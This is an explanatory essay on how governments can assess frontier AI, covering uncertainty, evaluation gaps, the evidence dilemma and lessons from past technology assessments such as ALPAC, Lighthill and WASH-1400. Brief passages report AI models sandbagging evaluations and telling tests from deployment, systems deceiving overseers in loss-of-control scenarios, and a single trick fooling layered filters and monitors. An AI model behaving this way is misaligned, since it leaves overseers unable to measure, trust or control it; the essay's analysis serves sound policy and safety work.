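# How to design a government assessment of advanced AI: technical rigour, foresight and stated uncertainty

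## What a government AI assessment is and why it is hard to do well

A government assessment of advanced AI is an official or officially commissioned report on what the most capable AI systems can do, what they may do next, and how sure anyone can be about either. Ministers, regulators and military planners read it to inform decisions, such as what to put in a bill. Specialists call the most capable systems "frontier AI", a term that covers both released models and those a company uses only internally. These systems are general-purpose, so the same model can write text, program, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without help.

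The term "government AI assessment" covers several quite different documents, and readers can easily misinterpret one by treating it as another.

### The forms an assessment takes

In a scientific synthesis, researchers collect published work and judge how far it can be relied on. The best-known one on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 governmental summit at Bletchley Park in England. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on evidence from before December 2025, took advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, and kept full control of the text. They made no specific policy recommendations. Their job was to synthesise existing research, so where that research is thin they could do little more than note the gap.

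An intelligence estimate starts from threats. US law calls for one every year, and the latest is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies. It uses information available up to 14 March 2026 and looks mainly at the next twelve months. AI gets about a page, just before quantum computing, and the focus is on rivals. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) quotes the assessment's judgement that China "is the most capable competitor in this field" and aims to take the lead from the United States by 2030. Outside readers have little means of checking this claim, and ODNI offers policymakers further information only in a classified setting.

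Scenario exercises describe possible futures without claiming that any of them will happen. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, contains five stories about the end of the decade. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and misaligned systems (ones that do not act as their makers intended) pose severe risks. The office calls the stories "not predictions" and did not estimate their likelihood, which it considered outside the scope of the exercise. A minister can therefore use them to test whether a plan for retraining office workers would work in all five futures, but not to judge how worried to be.

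A government can produce its own evidence through laboratory-style testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models tasks in a sealed-off environment, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or exploiting a flaw in a website, and counts the successes. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 after two years of such tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the headline figures in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which said models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber security tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The institute, too, did not recommend policy.

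Advice to a legislature goes further, because lawmakers want to know what to do. The US House intelligence committee published its own report in September 2026. Its main warning, according to *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (International Business Times, 2026), was that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster on the scale of 9/11. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is closer to a policy paper and contains arguments for particular measures, such as insurance incentives that would make safety profitable.

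Real assessments mix these forms, which can make them hard to read. In October 2026 President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force that has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the group will also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents, and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". He may well be right, but he took that position before the group had assessed anything, and readers of the report will have to separate its findings from such positions themselves.

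### Some basic concepts

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. The same likelihood often comes with different levels of confidence. An ordinary coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, a figure backed by centuries of experience. Someone who has never watched tennis could also sensibly give 50 per cent when asked which of two unknown players will win, but only because they know nothing about either. A reader who sees only "50 per cent" cannot tell the two cases apart, and they call for different responses. The reader can only plan for both outcomes of the coin toss, but it may be worth spending an afternoon finding out who the tennis players are.

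Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Nobody can check calibration on a single forecast, and many of the AI events that worry governments would happen once or never. Checking calibration therefore requires many forecasts of smaller events.

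False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports, such as promising that a bus will come in 11 minutes and 40 seconds when buses on that route often run a quarter of an hour late. AISI's own estimates show how easily this happens. The institute measures a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months, according to *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026). Two new models then beat that trend by a wide margin. A decimal place seems too precise for an estimate that had just moved by more than three months. The change in the estimate also matters because, over two years, a horizon that doubles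 every 8 months grows 8-fold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. AISI did warn readers against treating any one result as a precise measure.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. A system can score well on a benchmark but perform worse in real use, just as someone with full marks on a written driving test may not be safe on a wet motorway at night. This difference between test scores and performance in real use is called the evaluation gap.

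Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why test scores can mislead. Some models have been trained on the test questions. Other tests leave out the complications of real work, so an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can pass with code that runs but that a programmer must clean up before anyone can use it. Some harms also don't show up in the scores. In one study they cite, researchers tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark results barely changed.

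AI systems usually do better in tests than in real use. The reverse is a bigger problem for a security assessment, because a low score on a dangerous task may understate what the system can do. In experiments, some models have done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often than they did a year earlier.

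### Why the work is hard

Evidence about AI goes out of date within months. On 3 February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, a nonprofit that measures AI on software tasks, put the figure for that same month at 12 hours. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Bengio's team had anticipated this problem and issued an interim update in October 2025 because, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) recounts, the field was moving too fast for one annual report. The Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

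Tests also become outdated as models improve. *AI is getting better at security* (ITPro, 2026) notes that the longest task in AISI's cyber suite would take a human expert 12 hours. The newest models now complete the longest tasks nearly every time, even with a limit on how much text they may process. Without the limit, their success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, the length of task a model can reliably complete. A team in that position can conclude little more than that the true horizon is longer than its tasks can measure.

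Developers hold much of the best evidence about their models, including what data they trained on, what went wrong along the way and how the models did on internal tests. They keep a good deal of this to themselves, sometimes for fair reasons of trade secrecy or security. Even a government laboratory sees only what developers let it see. AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 it disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, a model from the US company Anthropic. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister responsible, quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, said that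 a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Access to a model just before its release may also come too late. AISI made this point in a letter to the Prime Minister that it published on 30 November 2026. According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them, so officials learn what AI can do after a long delay. The letter's main warning is that AI systems that help to build their successors could speed up progress markedly as early as 2027. Many of the statistics behind that warning come from the developers themselves, including Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of its research tasks in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. AISI openly acknowledged its reliance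 on developers' figures, and had no better source.

Experts disagree widely about the future of AI. Bengio and colleagues found little consensus on whether progress to 2030 will stall, continue or accelerate sharply. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning systems well beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027. Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI does a large share of AI research. Each generation might speed up the next, or progress might be held back by shortages of computing power and data and by the systems' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results. Neither polling more experts nor averaging their answers settles this. If half a panel expects a milestone in 2028 and the other half in 2060, the mean is 2044, which nobody on the panel expects.

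Readers also want one number, which is reasonable when a minister has ten minutes and needs a clear answer, but AI ability is uneven, or "jagged" as researchers call it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia, so an average would describe neither. Some studies found that programmers using AI finished certain tasks 20 to 30 per cent sooner, while another found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on complex tasks, although they believed that AI had sped them up. Even the time horizon depends on the success rate required. The systems that completed two-hour tasks half the time could manage only 25-minute tasks when they had to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

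The Government Office for Science refused to give probabilities for its scenarios. This avoids false precision, but readers still have to decide how much to spend on each danger, so they make their own rough estimates of how likely each scenario is, with less information than the authors had.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes quickly, and evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Governments therefore have to choose between acting before the evidence is in and waiting until it may be too late, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence is sensible unless the harm is already developing.

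Acting on a false alarm can do harm beyond the money spent. A government can write the wrong remedy into law and then be unable to change it. Some current rules apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, on the assumption that more computing means more capability. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power after training, when the model is answering, and the threshold may miss those gains. Clayton's worry about rivals also applies here, because a country that holds back over a danger that never comes may have given up a lead for nothing.

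*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. It points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" served to play down the urgency, delay regulation and protect the industries concerned. These precedents show that demands for proof can be a delaying tactic, but because the alarm turned out to be justified in both, they don't show how often early warnings are right.

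For some dangers, however, waiting for proof could leave too little time to prepare. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes this argument about loss of control, in which AI systems permanently escape human direction. Guarding against it would take years of technical work and institution-building. If progress is very fast and systems commonly deceive their overseers, proof could arrive with no time left to do that work. The report also acknowledges that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise.

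The choice is less stark because some actions impose little burden and a government can undo them. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards, even though they had no proof of danger. Casper and colleagues propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to look for risks and study them. This seems the strongest reply to the dilemma so far, since such rules are useful whether or not the risks turn out to be real.

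In an assessment, "there is no evidence of X" is a dangerous sentence. It can mean that competent testers looked hard and found nothing, that nobody looked, or that only the developer has the data. A minister will read it as reassurance in every case unless the writers say which they mean.

These difficulties also suggest an order of work, starting with the record of earlier technology assessments, because the teams behind them faced most of the same pressures and the outcomes are now known. The mandate and the questions come next, ahead of the experts, since the team must know its questions to work out whose knowledge it needs and which company secrets it must ask for. The team has to measure present systems before projecting anything, because measurement errors carry through into every trend line. Where trends are no longer a useful guide, it can ask experts for probabilities, and where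 those are hard to defend, it can turn to scenarios and to signs that would show which one is coming true. Only then can it settle how to word its findings. Review, updating and scoring happen last, but the team has to plan for them at the start, because nobody can score a forecast that is too vague to be wrong.

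## What earlier government technology assessments got right and wrong

Six earlier cases cover most of the choices an assessment team faces today: two early reports on machine intelligence, a calculation of the odds of a nuclear accident, an intelligence estimate, a permanent advisory office for a legislature, and a report on when quantum computers could break codes. These cases show how assessments fail but not how often, because they are hand-picked and people mostly remember the notorious ones.

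### Two reports on machine intelligence

By the early 1960s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research into machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The academy published the committee's findings as *Language and Machines* (1966).

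The committee thought the work might deserve funding either as good science relevant to the agencies or as a way to make translation cheaper or better soon. Pierce and his colleagues decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical gains, and they judged the field on that basis. This settled much of the result in advance, because the main question became whether the government needed cheaper translations soon.

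One federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 of them in an average month. Around 500 translators were looking for work through the government's employment rolls, where no employer was seeking a full-time translator. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation and had spent some $20 million over ten years on automating it. The Air Force's machine system, which relied on people to correct its output, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside contractors, and took an average of 109 days to deliver a document.

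The machine translations were also poor. In a reading test on physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 21 per cent slower and understood 29 per cent less than those who read human translations. After a human had edited the output, readers were still 11 per cent slower and understood 13 per cent less.

The committee also printed recent output next to sentences from a famous 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw. Engineers had built the 1954 system to handle a small set of chosen sentences, whereas the newer systems had to translate general scientific text without preparation, and two of the four were still prototypes. He is right that the comparison is a poor measure of progress. But it does show how far a demonstration on selected text had misled the people funding the research, which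 was the committee's point. This is an early example of an evaluation gap.

The committee's handling of a test in which 22 translators corrected machine output is harder to excuse. Eight found the work more difficult than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. Hutchins points out that the committee nevertheless quoted at length a translator who had hated it.

The committee wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden success very unlikely but said nobody could rule one out. It gave no dates or numerical probabilities. It also printed the view of Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but called the timing "anybody's guess".

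The academy's own reviewers feared that the report might end support for all computer research on language, so they had Pierce write a statement proposing $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that research, and published it at the front. The statement didn't help much. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's work in *Science*, repeated the line about "immediate prospect" and wrote that the bloom was "off the rose". According to Hutchins, substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, and researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in it.

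The funding decision was still defensible. Hutchins agrees that the systems were bad and did not justify their cost, and some projects had lost their funding years before the committee reported. He faults the committee for considering only the US government's needs and ignoring businesses that had to work in several languages. Research on those problems continued in Europe and Japan while the United States fell behind.

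Britain had a similar episode a few years later. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the AI group at Edinburgh wanted an American computer. The council's chairman commissioned a report from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, because he came from outside the field. The council printed his survey with four replies, so the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains both the criticism and the field's answers to it.

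Lighthill spent two months reading, and writing to researchers. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar went through Lighthill's papers and found that Lighthill charged for 39 full days at £12.60 a day. Agar also found that the council had given this supposedly independent reviewer a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" about what the report was expected to find, and mentions the council's worries about cost.

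Lighthill divided the field into the automation of particular tasks, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" of general robots and problem-solving programs meant to connect them. He saw respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, and very little in the bridge. His main explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses between two options at every step has 1,024 possible paths after ten steps and more than a billion after thirty, so even a faster computer soon can't search them all. He thought programs succeeded only when people had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject.

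James Lighthill called his survey of AI research a "highly personal view" and gave no probabilities. He also left out a summary because he thought such a report could help only people who read all of it. The survey nevertheless led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

Lighthill's judgements have a better record than his reputation suggests. In 1972 respected scientists wrote to him that a general machine intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He was right to advise scepticism. He was also right that the 1970s were too early for computer tutors that used natural language with any sizeable body of knowledge. His open-ended claim that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" has held up less well than these dated ones, since postal services were using it by the 1990s.

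Some experts agreed with Lighthill at the time. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote that he basically accepted the conclusions. Donald Michie of Edinburgh, whose research was most threatened, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and had rushed. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers. A council with limited money could reasonably have declined to fund robots on this evidence. Nobody can now tell how much of the advice came from Lighthill and how much from the council's hints, which is a good reason to publish a reviewer's instructions with the review.

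ALPAC and Lighthill were broadly sound on the systems they reviewed, but they gave few dates for their forecasts and didn't specify what would change their minds. ALPAC could have written: "We do not expect useful unedited translation of scientific papers within ten years. We would reconsider if readers understood raw machine output about as well as human translations." That would have supported the same cuts, and officials would have known when to look again.

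### The odds of a reactor accident

In 1957 American officials estimated the worst damage a large reactor accident could do, but considered its probability impossible to estimate. About fifteen years later, a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT set out to calculate the probability as well. Some officials were nervous, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one of them, Stephen Hanauer, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The team published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, in October 1975.

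No commercial reactor had ever suffered a core melt, the accident that mattered most, so the team couldn't estimate the odds by counting past cases. Instead it calculated them from failure rates for individual pumps, valves and human actions, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows the sequences that could come next. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards through its possible causes. Engineers then combine the failure rates along the branches.

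The hard part is knowing whether the failures are independent. Suppose an accident requires two valves to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in a million times. But if a fire disables both valves once in 10,000 times, the true risk is about a hundred times greater. Engineers call this a common cause failure.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with error bounds. The figure was so controversial that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator, appointed a review group that included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds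 were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much. Thin data and common cause failures could have made the estimate too optimistic. Rasmussen's team had also built in regulators' habitual caution and ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made it more pessimistic.

An interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Harold Lewis, who chaired the group, whether the findings might be right with no way to measure whether they were. He answered, "That's exactly right." Others were more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, contains an argument that the risk was probably lower than the team had calculated and at most four times higher.

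The reviewers' sharpest complaints were about how the team had presented its work. They called the full study "inscrutable" because it was so hard to follow, which had also made it difficult for outsiders to check. Policymakers and the public mostly read the executive summary, and Lewis and colleagues found that it described the study badly and played down the uncertainty. In January 1979 the regulator's chairman sent Congress a policy statement responding to the review (Hendrie, 1979). WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the commissioners' conclusion that they no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

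Ten weeks later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had modelled only two plants, neither of this design, but it had concluded that small leaks, operating disturbances and human error were important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect that finding.

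The team's list of dangers therefore proved more useful than its estimate of the overall chance of a core melt. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a core melt in that time was under 2 per cent. One accident does not disprove that estimate, but it fits better with the reviewers' suspicion that the error bounds were too narrow.

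The reviewers had endorsed the method itself, though one member doubted that it could give high confidence in a low core-melt figure. Regulators kept the method. In NUREG-1150, a successor study of five plants, analysts filled gaps in the data with formal expert elicitation, a structured way to obtain probabilities from specialists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a special committee review a June 1989 draft. The commission says risk calculations now play a major role in its decisions, alongside engineering judgement.

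AI assessors face the valve problem whenever a developer describes its safeguards as layers. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, provided their failures are independent. A single trick that fools both would make that number meaningless. Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are too thin, analysts should map the possible sequences of events and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify". An AI team could follow that advice by ranking the ways its safeguards might fail and giving an upper bound where it has one, without estimating an overall probability.

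### One witness counted many times

In September 2002, US senators who were about to vote on war with Iraq asked the intelligence agencies for an estimate of its weapons. Such estimates normally take months, but the agencies finished *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (National Intelligence Council, 2002) in about three weeks. They pooled the intelligence they already had, including human sources, intercepted communications and satellite images.

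The October 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes stated confidence and likelihood in words. It expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. In 2005, the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

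The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested mainly on a single Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence was handling. He supplied roughly a hundred reports, but he had made the story up. American military intelligence had already identified another source who seemed to support him as a fabricator, but the warning never reached the analysts who needed it.

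Sources that rely on the same person can all be wrong together, which is a common cause failure. If four independent sources each have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is below 1 per cent, but if all four are repeating one man, it is still 30 per cent. The analysts reasonably assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, since it had hidden them from inspectors before. But this assumption let them treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding, so almost nothing could count against their conclusion.

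Energy Department experts doubted that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were meant for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The classified estimate recorded these objections, but the public version, released in October 2002, dropped them and many of the caveats, so most people read a more certain document than the analysts had written. The summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had similarly sounded more certain than the full study.

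Assessors should therefore have high confidence only when the evidence has several independent origins, regardless of how many reports repeat it. A newspaper story, a think-tank paper and an official letter about how much AI speeds up research may all rely on one company's measurement of its own staff. If so, the assessment has only one source, a company with something to gain.

### Two years for an answer

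The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its committees on technical questions. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. For each major study, the staff assembled an advisory panel of scientists and representatives of companies and interest groups, who criticised the plans and drafts. The staff kept responsibility for the text, so they could include people with strong interests without giving any of them a veto.

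Staff at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described options and their likely consequences and left the choice to elected members. They expressed uncertainty mostly in words rather than numbers, though they could be blunt. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office stood by it.

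The office published around 750 reports, but a full study often took one and a half to two years, so a bill could pass or fail before the study was finished. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, ended its funding. Some critics had complained that the office was slow, and others thought it favoured the Democrats despite its balanced board. The closure is weak evidence about the quality of the office's work because it came amid general cuts. Offering options instead of recommendations may have kept the office out of some fights, but it did not convince enough members that they needed the office.

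Working quickly also has drawbacks, as the three-week estimate on Iraq shows. A team assessing AI needs both a slow product and a fast one. It could publish a full assessment every year or two, with short updates in between that cover only what has changed since the main report stopped considering new findings. It would also be wise to write the delivery dates into the mandate.

### A dated judgement on quantum computers

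Much of the world's encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. RSA-2048, a widely used scheme, is secure as long as nobody can factor a 617-digit number. Ordinary computers can't do this, but a large enough quantum computer could. ODNI asked the National Academies how close such a machine was, and a committee of physicists, computer scientists and engineers answered in *Quantum Computing* (National Academies, 2019).

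The committee reviewed the published research and wrote that it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within the next decade. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are error-prone, so a practical machine must combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. The committee proposed tracking progress by counting physical qubits at a fixed error rate at first, then logical qubits once engineers could make them.

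Governments could act sensibly without trusting the forecast, because changing the world's encryption takes many years and an eavesdropper can store messages today and decode them later. The committee therefore recommended preparing new encryption at once, even if the threat was more than a decade away.

Later research has brought the threat closer by reducing the number of qubits needed to break RSA encryption. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that number in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut it at least twenty-fold, but with a run lasting up to a week. Both papers assume the same error rate, so the whole reduction comes from better algorithms and error correction. The largest machines of 2025 remained far too small, and the committee's judgement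 still held. But someone following only the hardware would have thought the gap was closing more slowly than it was.

An assessment that names a dangerous capability needs to track both what systems can do and how much is required to do harm. For AI, that could mean measuring how well models help with a cyber attack and, separately, how much computing power or skill the attack needs. One weakness of the committee's wording is that "highly unexpected" could mean 1 per cent to one official and 10 per cent to another, even with a date attached.

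### What bulk studies of forecasts have found

Several researchers have scored large sets of old technology forecasts, not just the famous cases. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, took 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered likely by the end of the twentieth century. Judges decided that fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80 per cent of those in computers and communications had.

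*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts from many documents on nine characteristics that might explain their accuracy. Only two made a statistically significant difference. Numerical methods, such as extending a measured trend, did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too early as too late, so simply adding a few years to a forecast does not correct it. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while numerical methods were better at predicting when.

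Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, had specialists score predictions from the 1990s about warfare around 2020 and found that these long-range forecasts were quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon, which fits Albright's result.

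The record of AI forecasts is less encouraging. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in, and the experts' dates were much like everyone else's. Where the predicted date had not yet passed, the researchers could show that forecasters disagreed, but not that any particular prediction was wrong.

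These studies have weaknesses. Kahn and Wiener made one list in one year, so its 100 entries are far from 100 independent tests. Scorers judge forecasts with hindsight and have to decide what vague ones meant. They also tend to leave out forecasts that are too vague to score, and those may well be worse than the rest. Numerical methods may have done better partly because people use them where there is a smooth trend to extend, and for decades computing had the smoothest. None of the four studies is a controlled experiment that applied different methods to the same questions.

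Even so, the results give an AI team a starting point. It can use measured trends for dates a few years away, ask experts mainly whether a capability will arrive, and give wider ranges for anything more than a decade off. It can also word its forecasts more precisely. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents were about as accurate as others but needed more interpretation before anyone could score them. For example, two fair judges could disagree today about whether ALPAC's "immediate prospect" meant two years or ten, and so about when the committee's forecast expired.

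## Fixing the mandate and writing the questions

A mandate is the document in which a government commissions an assessment and sets its terms. Findings are often vague because the mandate doesn't say what readers have to decide, so the team cannot tell which details matter to them. The 1966 committee on machine translation had to work out for itself what its sponsors were paying for, which they could have told it at the start.

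### What a mandate has to settle

The mandate should name the decision the assessment serves and the person who will take it. A health minister who may tighten the rules on ordering synthetic DNA needs to know how far AI models help a novice in a laboratory, while an employment minister with a retraining budget needs to know which jobs are shrinking. They may be worried about the same model but need almost entirely different evidence. The team can quickly check a proposed question by asking the minister what they would do if the answer were "very likely" and what they would do if it were "very unlikely". If they would do the same thing either way, the team should spend its time on another question.

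Part of setting the scope is deciding whose AI to cover. A mandate limited to products on the market would exclude the in-house models that a security ministry most needs to know about. Deciding whether to cover benefits is harder. A minister weighing a restriction needs to know what the country would lose by it, but a team that covers twenty topics in four months will write only a few paragraphs on each.

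The report should be due before the decision it is meant to inform. If a parliament votes on a bill in June, a report in July is too late. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sometimes reported too late. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. The mandate should therefore require short updates between main reports. It should also set an evidence cut-off, the date after which the team stops considering new findings.

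A classified assessment can draw on intercepted messages and company secrets, but outsiders cannot check it, so many governments will want both a secret version and a public one. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq left out the analysts' objections. To prevent this, a mandate should require the public text to keep every likelihood, caveat and dissent, and to omit only details that would expose a source or a trade secret.

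Governments also have to decide whether an assessment should make recommendations or only present evidence. Recommendations give ministers something to act on, but they also give people who dislike them a reason to attack the evidence, and authors who know what they want to recommend may slant their findings to support it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, follows the Office of Technology Assessment's middle way. Its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) lets teams list policy options without endorsing any.

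Before listing options, a GAO team has to state a policy objective, which affects what goes on the list. If the objective is to keep novices from making biological weapons with AI's help, the options might include screening DNA orders and requiring safeguards in models. If it is to keep the country's AI industry ahead of its rivals, the same team would write a different list, which might not include DNA screening. The mandate should name whoever writes the objective, because that choice rules out some options before the team starts its list.

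Finally, the mandate should settle who may change the text. The *International AI Safety Report* was written by scientists who had full control of its content, while GAO asks federal agencies and outside experts for comments on its drafts. Agencies should have a chance to correct errors and protect secrets. But an official who can also soften a judgement will be tempted to do so when it embarrasses the government, and readers would not know. The mandate can prevent this by letting officials comment on anything, giving the authors the final word on findings, and requiring the authors to publish the comments they reject and explain why.

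### A procedure to borrow

GAO began assessing technologies in 2002, seven years after Congress stopped funding its own assessment office. Its staff start by discussing scope with the members of Congress who asked for the work. They consider how mature the technology is, who has relevant expertise, and whether policy options belong in the report. Then they write a design and a work plan, so that requesters and advisers can object while changes are still easy to make. After that, they gather most of their evidence, draft findings and send them out for review.

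The handbook groups the aims of an assessment into three kinds: describing the state of a technology and the obstacles to developing it, assessing what could go well or badly when people use it, and setting out what policymakers could do. An AI team should take them in that order, because it can't judge what a bank risks by using an AI agent until it knows what the agent can do. The sample questions are deliberately broad. *Emerging Technology Adoption*, a checklist based on the handbook's 2019 edition, begins with "What is the current state of the technology?" A full answer for AI would be far too long, so the team needs to narrow the question to one ability and one decision.

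Another weakness of GAO's procedure is that the outside experts who help design a study may later review it. People who helped choose the question are less likely to notice that it was the wrong one, so a few reviewers should have had no part in the design. GAO also developed its approach to policy options on subjects such as irrigation and 5G networks, but with frontier AI, the best systems are often unreleased and the facts can change between the design and the draft. GAO teams revisit their design as they go, which helps them respond to changing facts but doesn't help them assess unreleased systems.

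### The Super Intelligence Force

The American task force under Jay Clayton has a very different mandate. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 as the Super Intelligence Force. According to the announcement, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its task is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect and benefit all Americans.

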